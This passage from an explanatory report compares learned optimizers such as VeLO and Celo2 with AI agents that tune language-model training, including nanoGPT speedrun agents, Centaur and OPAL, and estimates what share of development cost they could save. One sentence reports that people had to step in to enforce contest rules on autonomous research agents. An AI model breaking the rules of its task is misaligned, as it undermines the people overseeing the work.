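The limit on steps matters for large models too. Imbue's 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, which would take 200,000 steps even with batches of 10 million tokens.

Larger batches would reduce the number of steps. On two small transformers, VeLO could use batches about ten times larger than hand-designed optimizers could before its results got worse, but it did not have this advantage on the 100-million-parameter language model.

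### An independent test

In 2023, Fady Rezk and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh published their own evaluation of VeLO, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* It compared VeLO with five standard optimizers, all with default settings, on four MLCommons workloads: classifying photographs from ImageNet, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting clicks on adverts, and predicting the properties of molecules with a graph network.

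The test followed the MLCommons rules:

1. Train each model several times with every optimizer, up to a time limit.
2. Take each optimizer's median result at 75% of the limit. The best of these becomes the target.
3. Measure how long each optimizer takes to reach the target.
4. Combine the times into a score. An optimizer that is fastest on every workload scores 1, and one that never reaches a target scores 0.

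The team set separate targets for the training data and for validation data, which the model doesn't train on. The table shows the scores based on time.

| Optimizer | Training score | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| SGD with momentum (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, planned for 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.74 |

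Adam was the fastest to all four training targets. VeLO reached only one within the time limit, on the graph network, and took 42% longer than Adam. This was only partly because its steps were slower. They took about 39% longer than a standard optimizer's on the advert model and 18% longer on ImageNet, but almost the same time on the other two workloads. When the team limited steps instead of time, VeLO reached two training targets, but needed about 50% more steps than Adam for each.

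On validation data, VeLO reached three of the four targets and Adam only one. The Edinburgh team suspects this is partly because VeLO fits the training data less closely, so it is less prone to overfitting (learning details of the training data that don't apply to new data).

The ImageNet results support this explanation. Adam classified 98.6% of the training images correctly but only 69.9% of the validation images. VeLO scored 97.4% and 72.9%, and the shorter VeLO run scored 95.7% and 73.2%. A run with tuned hyperparameters got only 92.0% of the training images right but did best on the validation images, with 77.5%.

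Better validation results are useful whatever their cause, but this advantage probably wouldn't carry over to language-model pretraining. In pretraining, a model sees most of its text only once and has much less chance to overfit, so a slower fall in training loss usually means a worse model.

VeLO's results in the test also depended heavily on the number of steps the user enters. When the team planned the run for the full time limit, VeLO reached the training target on the graph network but missed the one for adverts. Planning for 75% of the limit reversed these results. A user would need trials to find out which plan works better, and VeLO was meant to make such trials unnecessary.

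### Why do the two evaluations disagree?

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference. Adam had no learning-rate schedule in the 83-task comparison, while the Edinburgh team gave it warmup and cosine decay. But Adam did have a schedule in Metz and colleagues' own MLCommons test, and VeLO still matched or beat it on five of six workloads.

VeLO was meta-trained to minimize the loss at the end of a run, and its loss often falls sharply just before the end, so a test of final loss suits it better than a test of how quickly it reaches a target. But the Edinburgh team also compared final training losses after a fixed number of steps, and VeLO had the lowest on only one of the four workloads.

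That workload was the graph network, the only one on which VeLO had lost to Adam in its designers' MLCommons test. With so few workloads, Adam's exact settings may be enough to change which optimizer wins.

The Edinburgh test is small, but it should have suited VeLO because the team chose tasks close to those used in meta-training. If an untuned Adam can reach training targets sooner on such tasks, users can't rely on VeLO's large speedups outside the 83-task benchmark. VeLO still looks like a reasonable choice for a small model that nobody has time to tune.

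### Celo cuts the cost of meta-training

Few research groups could repeat a project that took 4,000 TPU-months. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained a learned optimizer in 24 hours on one GPU, using four tiny image classifiers as practice tasks. Each classifier had 32 hidden neurons and worked on images of 8 by 8 pixels.

Celo has a small network that computes the update for each weight and an LSTM that sets one overall step size for the whole model. Its developers trained the update network first, froze it, and then trained the LSTM. They also rescaled the weights of the practice models to create more variety, a technique taken from VeLO.

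The score for the final results is the loss from Adam's best tuned run divided by Celo's loss, so a score above 1 means Celo did better. Celo scored 1.20. Training both parts at once lowered the score to 0.89, probably because the optimizer became too specialized in its four practice tasks. The update network without the LSTM scored 0.99, about level with tuned Adam, and Adam's update rule with a learned step size scored 1.06, so both parts contributed to Celo's gain.

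Celo's average speedup over tuned Adam was 1.86x, measured in training steps and excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This average comes from 17 small tasks, all taken from VeLO's benchmark, with runs of only 2,000 steps, so it is weak evidence of how Celo would perform on large models.

Celo also beat a smaller version of VeLO than the one Google released. The team shrank VeLO's LSTM from 512 units to 64 and retrained it on the same four tasks as Celo. The result suggests that Celo's design learns more from a small amount of training, but it doesn't show that 24 GPU-hours of training can replace the 4,000 TPU-months used for Google's version.

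### Celo2 gives the learning rate back to the user

Celo2 needs even less meta-training, 4.5 GPU-hours on the same kind of tiny image tasks. Moudgil and colleagues found that Celo's learned step sizes didn't carry over to large models, so Celo2 learns only the update rule, and the user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, as with AdamW.

At each step, Celo2 uses a network with eight neurons per hidden layer to compute a proposed update. It then applies Muon's orthogonalization and scales the result to a standard size. Without this scaling, the size of the network's output could drift on unfamiliar tasks. In the language-model tests, AdamW updated the embeddings.

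Celo2 stably trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than the models used in its meta-training. Its final result was better than tuned AdamW's, while VeLO didn't successfully train a model of this size. On an ImageNet task with 50,000 steps, 25 times as many as in any meta-training run, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps.

Celo2's stability at this size is a clear advance on VeLO, but its lead over AdamW may be partly due to AdamW's learning rate being set too low. That rate peaked at 0.0002 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. For a model of that size trained on 13 billion tokens, the four scaling laws compared earlier predict best rates from about 0.0004 to 0.0019. Those laws come from other setups, but they all suggest that a higher rate would have worked better.

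The comparison with Muon shows more clearly what the learned part adds. On a 124-million-parameter model, the team tested a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the output of its learned network instead of a running average of the gradient. The final losses were nearly the same, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The default version of Celo2 did slightly worse, at 3.3679. In this test, then, nearly all of Celo2's benefit could have come from the part that people designed.

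Celo2 brings back the learning rate, so it needs the tuning that VeLO was meant to eliminate. The team tried seven learning rates and three values of weight decay for its language models. The best learning rate was 0.000464 for a model with 30 million parameters and 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion, 23 times lower. A developer therefore couldn't copy the rate from a small proxy model. Celo2 may reduce the compute for the final run, but it does little to reduce the compute or staff time spent on tuning.

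Celo2 also took about 1.3 times as long as Adam because of the orthogonalization, so it would need a token speedup of more than 1.3 to save time. This overhead should be smaller with large batches, as it is for Muon. A version without orthogonalization ran as fast as Adam but reached a higher loss than the full version.

### ELO practises the later parts of training

Meta-training usually starts each practice run from random weights, so the optimizer gets much more practice at the start of training than at the later stages, where it is more likely to fail. Huang and colleagues designed Efficient Long-hOrizon learning (ELO) to shift more of the practice to those later stages. They save each practice model at the point where its loss was lowest and start about 80% of new runs from a saved model.

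Early in its own training, a learned optimizer can easily ruin a partly trained model, which makes the gradient estimates very noisy. ELO therefore starts by training the learned optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon, then gradually shifts the goal from copying that optimizer's updates to lowering the loss, so that the learned optimizer can eventually outperform the one it copied.

Meta-training the ELO version of Celo2 took less than seven GPU-hours. This version beat tuned AdamW on every task in the study, and it also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss, but the ELO version still improved on the original Celo2.

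The change in the ranking may not be due to model size alone, because the largest model also had fewer training tokens per parameter, about 8 instead of 20. But Huang and colleagues say that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed optimizers do. They think larger-scale meta-training would help, and suggest combining ELO with muP.

Wen and colleagues measured a token speedup of about 1.1 for ordinary Muon over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. If Muon's speedup was similar in the ELO test, the learned optimizer's speedup over AdamW was below 1.1, a small gain at best for a model of this size.

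| Optimizer | Meta-training | Largest language model tested | What the user still sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion parameters; worse than untuned Adafactor | number of steps, sometimes weight decay |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion; ahead of AdamW | learning rate, schedule, weight decay |
| Celo2 with ELO | under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion; ahead of AdamW, behind Muon | learning rate, schedule, weight decay |

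### Who uses learned optimizers?

VeLO is "seldom used by our community today", according to Janson and colleagues, who built the PyLO software library to change that. They blame practical obstacles, including slow update steps and the lack of an easy way to share trained optimizers. Another obstacle is that Google wrote VeLO for JAX, a software framework much less popular than PyTorch. PyLO provides faster PyTorch versions of both VeLO and a smaller learned optimizer.

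These obstacles may have put off researchers with small models, for whom VeLO works best. Developers of large models have a better reason to avoid it, since it failed on large models in its designers' own tests. PyLO lets users add a learning-rate schedule and weight decay to a learned optimizer. Janson and colleagues found that this sometimes improved results substantially, but each addition brings back settings that someone has to choose.

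The newer optimizers are still research projects. Moudgil and colleagues hope that Celo2 will develop enough to train foundation models (large general-purpose models), and Huang and colleagues say that hand-designed optimizers are the dominant choice in practice. Google uses Lion for its search ads, but Lion doesn't count as a learned optimizer because it contains no neural network.

### When does meta-training pay for itself?

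Suppose meta-training takes compute $M$, a later training run would normally take compute $C$, and the learned optimizer gives a compute speedup of $s$. Each run saves $C(1 - 1/s)$, so the number of runs needed to recover the cost is

$$n = \frac{M}{C\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

Moudgil and colleagues estimate that meta-training VeLO took about ten times the compute of GPT-3. For later runs the size of GPT-3, $M$ is therefore $10C$:

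| Compute speedup | GPT-3-size runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 110 |
| 1.2 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 4 | about 13 |

The speedup has to be calculated after counting the optimizer's own overhead. If VeLO reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.1 but added 2% to the compute for each step, it would take about 138 runs, instead of 110, to save as much compute as was used to train VeLO.

The estimate of ten GPT-3 runs is probably based on the chips' full capacity. If we count only the arithmetic they performed, the total might be closer to one GPT-3 run, and a speedup of 1.1 would then save that much compute after about 11 runs. But nobody else could use the chips during that time, so the higher figure is fairer unless they would otherwise have been idle, as many of Google's chips were.

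Training one of the largest models, with 110 times the compute of GPT-3, would recover even the higher estimate of meta-training compute in a single run if the speedup were 1.1. But VeLO hasn't shown any speedup on models anywhere near that size. It was slower than the baseline on the 8-billion-parameter language model, and slower runs can't recover the compute used for meta-training.

VeLO works on small models, but each run saves very little compute. Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours. If a model takes one chip-hour to train, a 4-times speedup saves 45 minutes, and it would take about 3.9 million such runs to save as much compute as VeLO's training used. VeLO saves more if it also makes tuning trials unnecessary. If one VeLO run replaces a search over 15 learning rates, it saves 14 chip-hours, and the number of models needed falls to about 209,000.

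Meta-training Celo2 took only 4.5 GPU-hours. A speedup of 1.1 would save that much on a single run that would otherwise take 50 GPU-hours, though this ignores the compute its designers used for earlier experiments. At 1.3 billion parameters, however, even the improved version with ELO was not faster than a well-tuned Muon. A developer deciding whether to use Celo2 for a large model would need to see that comparison at the model's size.

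## Are language-model agents better at tuning than the older tools?

A developer can also use a language-model agent for tuning. This is a program in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands. Unlike a Bayesian search, an agent can change parts of the training code that nobody listed as a setting. But in a comparison with equal training time, an older search method did as well as the best agent, and a combination of the two approaches did better than either.

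### How an agent tunes

The agent repeats a loop much like Vizier's:

1. Read the training code and the results of earlier trials.
2. Choose a change and edit the settings or the code.
3. Run a trial.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell. Otherwise go back to the previous version and try something else.

The language model replaces both the statistical model and the acquisition function. It relies on the past trials listed in its prompt and on what it learned about neural networks from the papers and code in its training data. It doesn't calculate how uncertain each untried setting is.

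Autoresearch, a small public repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, made this loop popular. The agent works on one file of code that trains a language model with about 50 million parameters on a single GPU. It can change anything in that file, including the model's size and shape, but can't edit the code that prepares the data. Every trial lasts five minutes, so the agent can run about 100 overnight.

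### Nine methods with 24 hours each

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (March 2026), Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues used autoresearch to compare agents with older methods. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training code, including four learning rates, the batch size and the number of layers. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated each search three times.

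The score is bits per byte, a form of the loss that measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The table also includes searches that used larger or smaller language models.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | – | 0.991 | – |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
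| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 27B | all the training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | all the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5 0.8B | 14 settings | 0.9766 | 13% |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

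When the agent could change only the 14 settings, it did worse than random search. It made tiny changes between trials and stayed close to where it had started. LLAMBO uses a language model to predict results inside a Bayesian search. Nearly half its trials crashed because the network was too big for the GPU's memory. That was about as many as in random search, even though LLAMBO's prompts listed the earlier crashes. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, learned to avoid settings that caused such crashes.

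Access to the code helped a lot. With Claude Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent came within 0.0002 of TPE, a gap far smaller than the typical difference between repeated searches. With a small model, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, it made no progress.

The comparison slightly favours the agents, because the 24 hours exclude the time the language models took to respond. But Claude Opus 4.6 is now several releases old, and a newer model might well beat TPE.

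*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports a more favourable result for its language-model tuner, LLMTuna, which needed fewer trials than Bayesian search with Optuna. LLMTuna can read files from the codebase as well as past results, which may have helped. But its developers tested it on their own project, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison of nine methods.

### Centaur combines the two

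Ferreira and colleagues built Centaur on CMA-ES, an older search method that draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution. It moves the distribution's centre towards the settings that did well, and adjusts its width and shape as it learns which settings should change together.

In 30% of trials, Centaur gives a language model the setting that CMA-ES proposes. It also gives the model the centre, width and shape of CMA-ES's search distribution, the five best settings so far and the last 20 trials. The model can replace the proposed setting, and nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates its distribution using the result, whether it or the model chose the setting.

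In one trial, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 examples at a time. The language model changed this to 64, because powers of two suit the hardware better, and also switched to a form of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES receives only scores, so it would have needed many trials to arrive at either choice.

Centaur matched TPE even with the 0.8-billion-parameter model; its lead of 0.0002 is too small to be meaningful with three searches per method. With Claude Opus 4.6, the lead was 0.0029, which is more convincing. Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When the 27-billion-parameter model handled 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, almost back to the starting point.

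It's less clear how the language model helps. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the model chose the settings in 32% of the trials but produced only 25% of the improvements. Its trials may still have steered CMA-ES towards better settings, since Centaur's results varied much less between searches than those of CMA-ES alone.

None of these methods saved compute on the task itself. Each search ran for 24 hours to tune a five-minute training run, and so used 288 times the run's compute.

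### The nanoGPT speedrun

Agents have improved quickly on longer research tasks. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled, even with detailed hints, to reproduce known improvements from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT model as efficiently as possible.

One track of the contest deals only with optimizers. Every contestant uses the same 124-million-parameter model and the same data. They can change the optimizer, the schedule, the starting weights and the hyperparameters, and whoever reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps wins. Training time doesn't count, so an optimizer that doubled the length of each step could still win.

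Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 runs of this task by agents built on 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry, still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with random seeds it couldn't choose, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts.

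Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result for each model. A selection:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best steps | Gap to the human entry closed | Agent time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days | 811 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days | 292 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days | not given |
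| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days | 963 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days | 185 |

Claude Fable 5's recipe gives a 1.21x speedup in steps over the tuned baseline, compared with 1.27x for the human entry. Fable had the most time. After 24 hours it led Opus 5 by only 35 steps, which is smaller than the typical gap of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model. For most models, Prime Intellect started several runs and continued only the most promising, so the table shows good runs rather than typical ones.

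Running more experiments didn't help much by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 and gained little from the extra ones. The best agents differed from the weaker ones mainly in how they handled noise. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, which was sometimes caused by a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline trials, removed parts that no longer helped, and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

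Some agents also did mathematics before using the GPUs. Kimi K3 noticed that Muon's usual formula leaves the strengths of the gradient's patterns uneven, ranging from about 0.68 to 1.13 after six passes. It found new coefficients that brought them all within 0.1% of 1, but when it trained with them, the loss rose slightly, from 3.287 to 3.289. This fits NVIDIA's finding that exact orthogonalization makes little difference.

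### Borrowed ideas

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the successful components resembled published ones, which were probably in the models' training data.

An earlier experiment suggests that agents depend heavily on other people's work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could read the contest's public entries. They used roughly 14,000 GPU-hours for about 10,000 training runs. Opus reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both fewer than the human record of 2,990 at the time. But when told to come up with new ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

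GPT-5.5 did far worse in the August test, where it stopped at 3,234 steps. It had no access to the public entries this time, but it also had much less compute and had to pass a stricter test, so the missing entries can't account for the whole difference.

The May agents saved less staff time than the word "autonomous" suggests, because people stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Opus repeatedly stopped as if it had finished and waited for instructions, once for two and a half hours, a problem Vizier doesn't have.

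Agents score lower on other tests, partly because those tests measure different things. Prime Intellect cites Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, which gave agents about 2.7 days on eight GPUs. They recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reported results on 2 December for 13 models on 45 tasks across AI development. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks.

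The 6.2% is better than it looks, because RSI Bench can count zero loss as perfect, and no language model can reach that. On such a scale, cutting a loss from 3.28 to 3.08 would close only 6.1% of the gap, even though that drop is larger than the penalty Bergsma and colleagues measured for a learning rate eight times too low. Fable's 81.7% is on a different scale, because it measures progress towards a result that people had already reached.

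### Do the recipes work on other models?

If the speedrun recipe were useful only for the speedrun, finding it would not have been worth the compute. The search used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours. The training runs in the May experiment averaged 1.4 GPU-hours each, so a recipe that removes 17% of the steps would save about 0.24 GPU-hours per run. It would take around 7,000 such runs to save as much compute as the search used.

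If the recipe gave the same speedup on a large model, with no extra time per step, it would save about 171,000 GPU-hours on a final run of a million. But Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods found in this kind of speedrun will scale, and there are good reasons for doubt. Muon's lead over AdamW shrank on larger models in Wen and colleagues' tests, and some of the agents' gains came from fine adjustments to one model, one data set and one batch size.

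The autoresearch results have a similar limit. Each trial selects for whatever learns fastest in five minutes on one type of GPU, which favours networks that run quickly. A bigger model and a different schedule would probably do better in a longer run.

Developers have since used at least one optimizer from the speedrun track to train a very large model. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an open language model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Its pretraining on 18 trillion tokens ended on 5 November 2026. The developers used MuonH, the version of Muon with Hyperball also entered in the speedrun, for most of the model's weight matrices.

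People designed MuonH, however, so we can't tell from the Marin run whether the recipes that agents assembled would work as well. MuonH's learning rate also didn't simply carry over from small models. The Marin team fitted a formula in which the best rate falls by about 21% whenever either the network's width or the amount of data doubles. An update rule can therefore be useful at many sizes even if its settings have to change.

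OpenRSI has published a preview of a planned benchmark that could test this directly. Agents would design an optimizer, and the organizers would score it on six models, ranging from 550 million parameters trained on 2.9 billion tokens to 2.5 billion parameters trained on 18.6 billion tokens. A recipe that fits only the smallest model should do badly on the larger ones. Each attempt would take 18,432 GPU-hours, about 11 times the compute of Fable's speedrun.

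### Training an agent to extrapolate

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict good settings for expensive training runs from the results of cheap ones. muTransfer and scaling laws do the same job with formulas.

The team first collected results from experiments on model shape, pretraining hyperparameters, data mixtures and reinforcement learning, which had used more than a million GPU-hours in total. During training, the agent received the best settings from small experiments and had a few attempts to find good settings for a medium-sized one. It learned first by imitating successful attempts and then through reinforcement learning, which rewarded better choices. In the final test, it received results from medium-sized experiments and had to choose settings for larger runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion training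 tokens.

Looking up a stored result takes seconds, so the agent could practise on thousands of experiments without training any new models. But it could only try settings that someone had already tested. Guo and colleagues report that it beat a range of other methods on experiments it hadn't seen. A well-funded developer can still run several trials on models of this size, so the method hasn't yet been tested on models too large for that, where it would be most valuable.

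### OPAL rewrites the optimizer during the run

All the agents described so far run many trials and then produce a recipe. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without the trials in *Reactive Optimizers*. In their system, OPAL ("optimizer with an agent in the loop"), an agent watches a single training run and rewrites the optimizer's code as the run proceeds. The agent can change the schedule, respond to a sudden jump in the loss, or give one group of weights a different update rule.

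Population-based training also changes settings during a run, but it trains many copies of the model. VeLO adapts its updates during a run, but it first needed an enormous amount of meta-training. OPAL trains one copy and needs no meta-training of its own, because it uses a general-purpose model, which was Claude Opus 5.5 in these experiments.

Bai and colleagues tested OPAL on setups that nobody had tuned a recipe for. They trained the speedrun model on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, or on English with a quarter of the usual batch size. In each case, OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the speedrun's leaderboard, after the team made natural adjustments to those recipes. OPAL also improved an image generator, LightningDiT. FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, fell from 2.18 with the official AdamW recipe to 1.83 with OPAL.

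These baselines weren't hard to beat, because researchers rarely tune optimizers for image generators thoroughly. A test on Amharic text included a stronger baseline. The score is the number of bits needed to encode each sentence, so lower is better.

| Recipe | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Official recipe | 83.48 |
| Official recipe with OPAL | 81.11 |
| Official recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
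| Best learning rate from the sweep, with OPAL | 80.73 |

In a single run, OPAL achieved about 90% of the gain from the learning-rate sweep. It added very little when the learning rate was already well tuned. Most of the experiments were run only once (the Chinese and Thai results are averages of three runs), so a difference as small as 0.16 bits could be chance. OPAL therefore looks more useful for avoiding a learning-rate search than for beating a well-tuned optimizer.

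Waiting for the agent could also become expensive on large models. A ten-minute pause in training loses 1.3 GPU-hours on eight GPUs, but about 1,700 on a cluster of 10,000. A mistake in the new code could damage a model that is too expensive to train again, so the developers would need to save copies often.

### Who gets the credit?

TPE, Vizier and VeLO are narrow tools that can do little except tune or train other models. The agents in this section are general models that also write software, answer questions and do mathematics, so if one makes training cheaper, that isn't evidence of what narrow tools can do.

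Only part of a hybrid's improvement should be credited to its language model. In the autoresearch comparison, the hybrid Centaur, using Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the score by 0.0171 from its starting point. TPE alone lowered it by 0.0142, about 83% as much, so only the remaining 17% of Centaur's improvement depended on having a general model, at least on this one small task.

A general-purpose agent can produce a narrow tool. A new update rule found by Fable would be a formula like Lion's, which anyone could use without running a language model. OPAL, by contrast, needs the agent throughout training.

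AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, is the best-known example of a general model speeding up the training of a very large one. Gemini models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the highest-scoring versions. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications, which made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

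A 1% cut is a speedup of about 1.01 times, which would save 10,000 GPU-hours on a run of a million. The cut came from faster arithmetic, with no change to the optimizer or its hyperparameters, so the result should be the same for any model that uses that code. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve also reduced this kind of work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

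## What share of the cost of a large model could these tools save?

AlphaEvolve's 1% cut applied to Gemini's training time, which is only part of what a model costs. A developer also pays for experiments and for the people who run them:

$$\text{total cost} = F + E + S$$

Here $F$ is the compute for the final run, $E$ is all other research and development (R&D) compute, and $S$ is staff. Let $q$ be the fraction of $E$ spent on hyperparameter search. Speeding up all training by a factor of $s$ saves $(F+E)(1-1/s)$, and halving the search cost saves $qE/2$.

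Suppose a hypothetical budget of 100 has 20 for the final run, 60 for experiments and 20 for staff, and that search accounts for a quarter of the experiment cost. Speeding up all training by a factor of 1.1 would save 7.3, and halving the search cost would save 7.5. Doing both would save 14.1, slightly less than the sum, because the speedup makes the search trials cheaper and so halving their cost saves less. Speeding up only the final run would save 1.8.

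### How much goes on the final run?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024, about 10% of it on the final runs of released models. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI took this to mean $2 billion spent on research compute in 2024.

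GPT-4.5 accounted for most of that 10%. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, so the 10% is rough.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of that spending went to final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about its video model Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.

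None of these estimates separates hyperparameter search from other experiments. The remaining compute also covers testing new ideas, training models the companies never released, and generating synthetic data, which is training text that another model writes.

### How much goes on staff?

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of development cost that went to staff for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Staff made up 29–49% of the cost when their pay included company shares, and about a fifth to a third when it did not. The team multiplied the number of named contributors by typical pay and by a guess at how much of their time each person had spent on the model. It also assumed that the whole project used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run.

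Staff account for a lower share in more recent accounts. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, so staff made up 25% of the combined amount. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year, a staff share of 28%. Both staff figures cover the whole company, including people who don't work on training.

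Much of the difference from the older estimates may come from how each source prices compute. Cottier and colleagues counted the value hardware loses while in use, and found that cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Doubling the price of compute would lower the staff share from 39%, the middle of their range, to 24%.

Press reports put 2025 spending by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, at $4.1 billion for training compute and $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs except running models for customers. Staff therefore accounted for at most 41% of the combined $7 billion.

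The next table repeats the calculation with these shares, still assuming that search makes up a quarter of the experiments. The Anthropic row uses OpenAI's final-run share, and the last row uses the middle of Cottier and colleagues' ranges.

| Budget | Final run | Experiments | Staff | Saved by 1.1x in all training | Saved by 1.1x in the final run only | Saved by halving search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
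| Invented | 20 | 60 | 20 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 17 | 58 | 25 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Z.ai, 2025 | 9 | 63 | 28 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6 | 53 | 41 (with other costs) | 5.3 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra | 28 | 33 | 39 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

### Which assumption matters most?

The sourced budgets differ a good deal, but making all training 1.1 times as fast saves between 5 and 7 percent of each one. Other assumptions affect the saving more than the choice of budget does. The table below starts from the invented budget and changes one assumption at a time.

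| Assumption | Low value | Saving | High value | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of the budget, with a speedup of 1.1 | 58.6% | 5.3 | 80% | 7.3 |
| Training that gets the 1.1x speedup | final run only | 1.8 | all | 7.3 |
| Compute speedup in all training | 1.1 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 22.9 |
| Search as a share of experiments, if its cost halves | 2.3% | 0.7 | 50% | 15 |
| Staff time that automation frees | 1% | 0.2 | 10% | 2 |

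The saving depends most on the size of the speedup, but the 1.4x figure comes from small models. At around a billion parameters, careful tests found a speedup of about 1.1x for ordinary Muon. If large models are similar, the biggest remaining uncertainty is how much developers spend on hyperparameter search.

The 2.3% comes from the GPT-3 experiment with muTransfer, where the search used 7% as much compute as the final run. That may be too low for a whole company, since every new architecture or data set can require another search. The 50% is a high guess. Halving the search cost saves more than a 1.1x speedup in all training only if search takes more than about 24% of the experiments.

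Even the 7.3 is closer to an upper bound than an estimate. A better optimizer doesn't speed up the generation of synthetic data, because the model that generates it is already trained. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Developers still pay for that time, and a better optimizer doesn't reduce it.

### Hours saved and results gained

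The staff percentages in the table are invented, and the real ones are hard to measure. If a tool tunes a model overnight and an engineer would have taken three days, it saves three days of the engineer's work. But if nobody would have tuned the model, the tool makes the model better without saving any time. AlphaEvolve both replaced weeks of expert effort with days of automated experiments and shortened Gemini's training.

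VeLO's success against the best of 1,000 NAdamW trials doesn't show how much staff time it saves, because hardly anyone would have run that many. People also tend to skip the tuning they expect to help least, so an improvement that nobody would otherwise have looked for may not be worth much.

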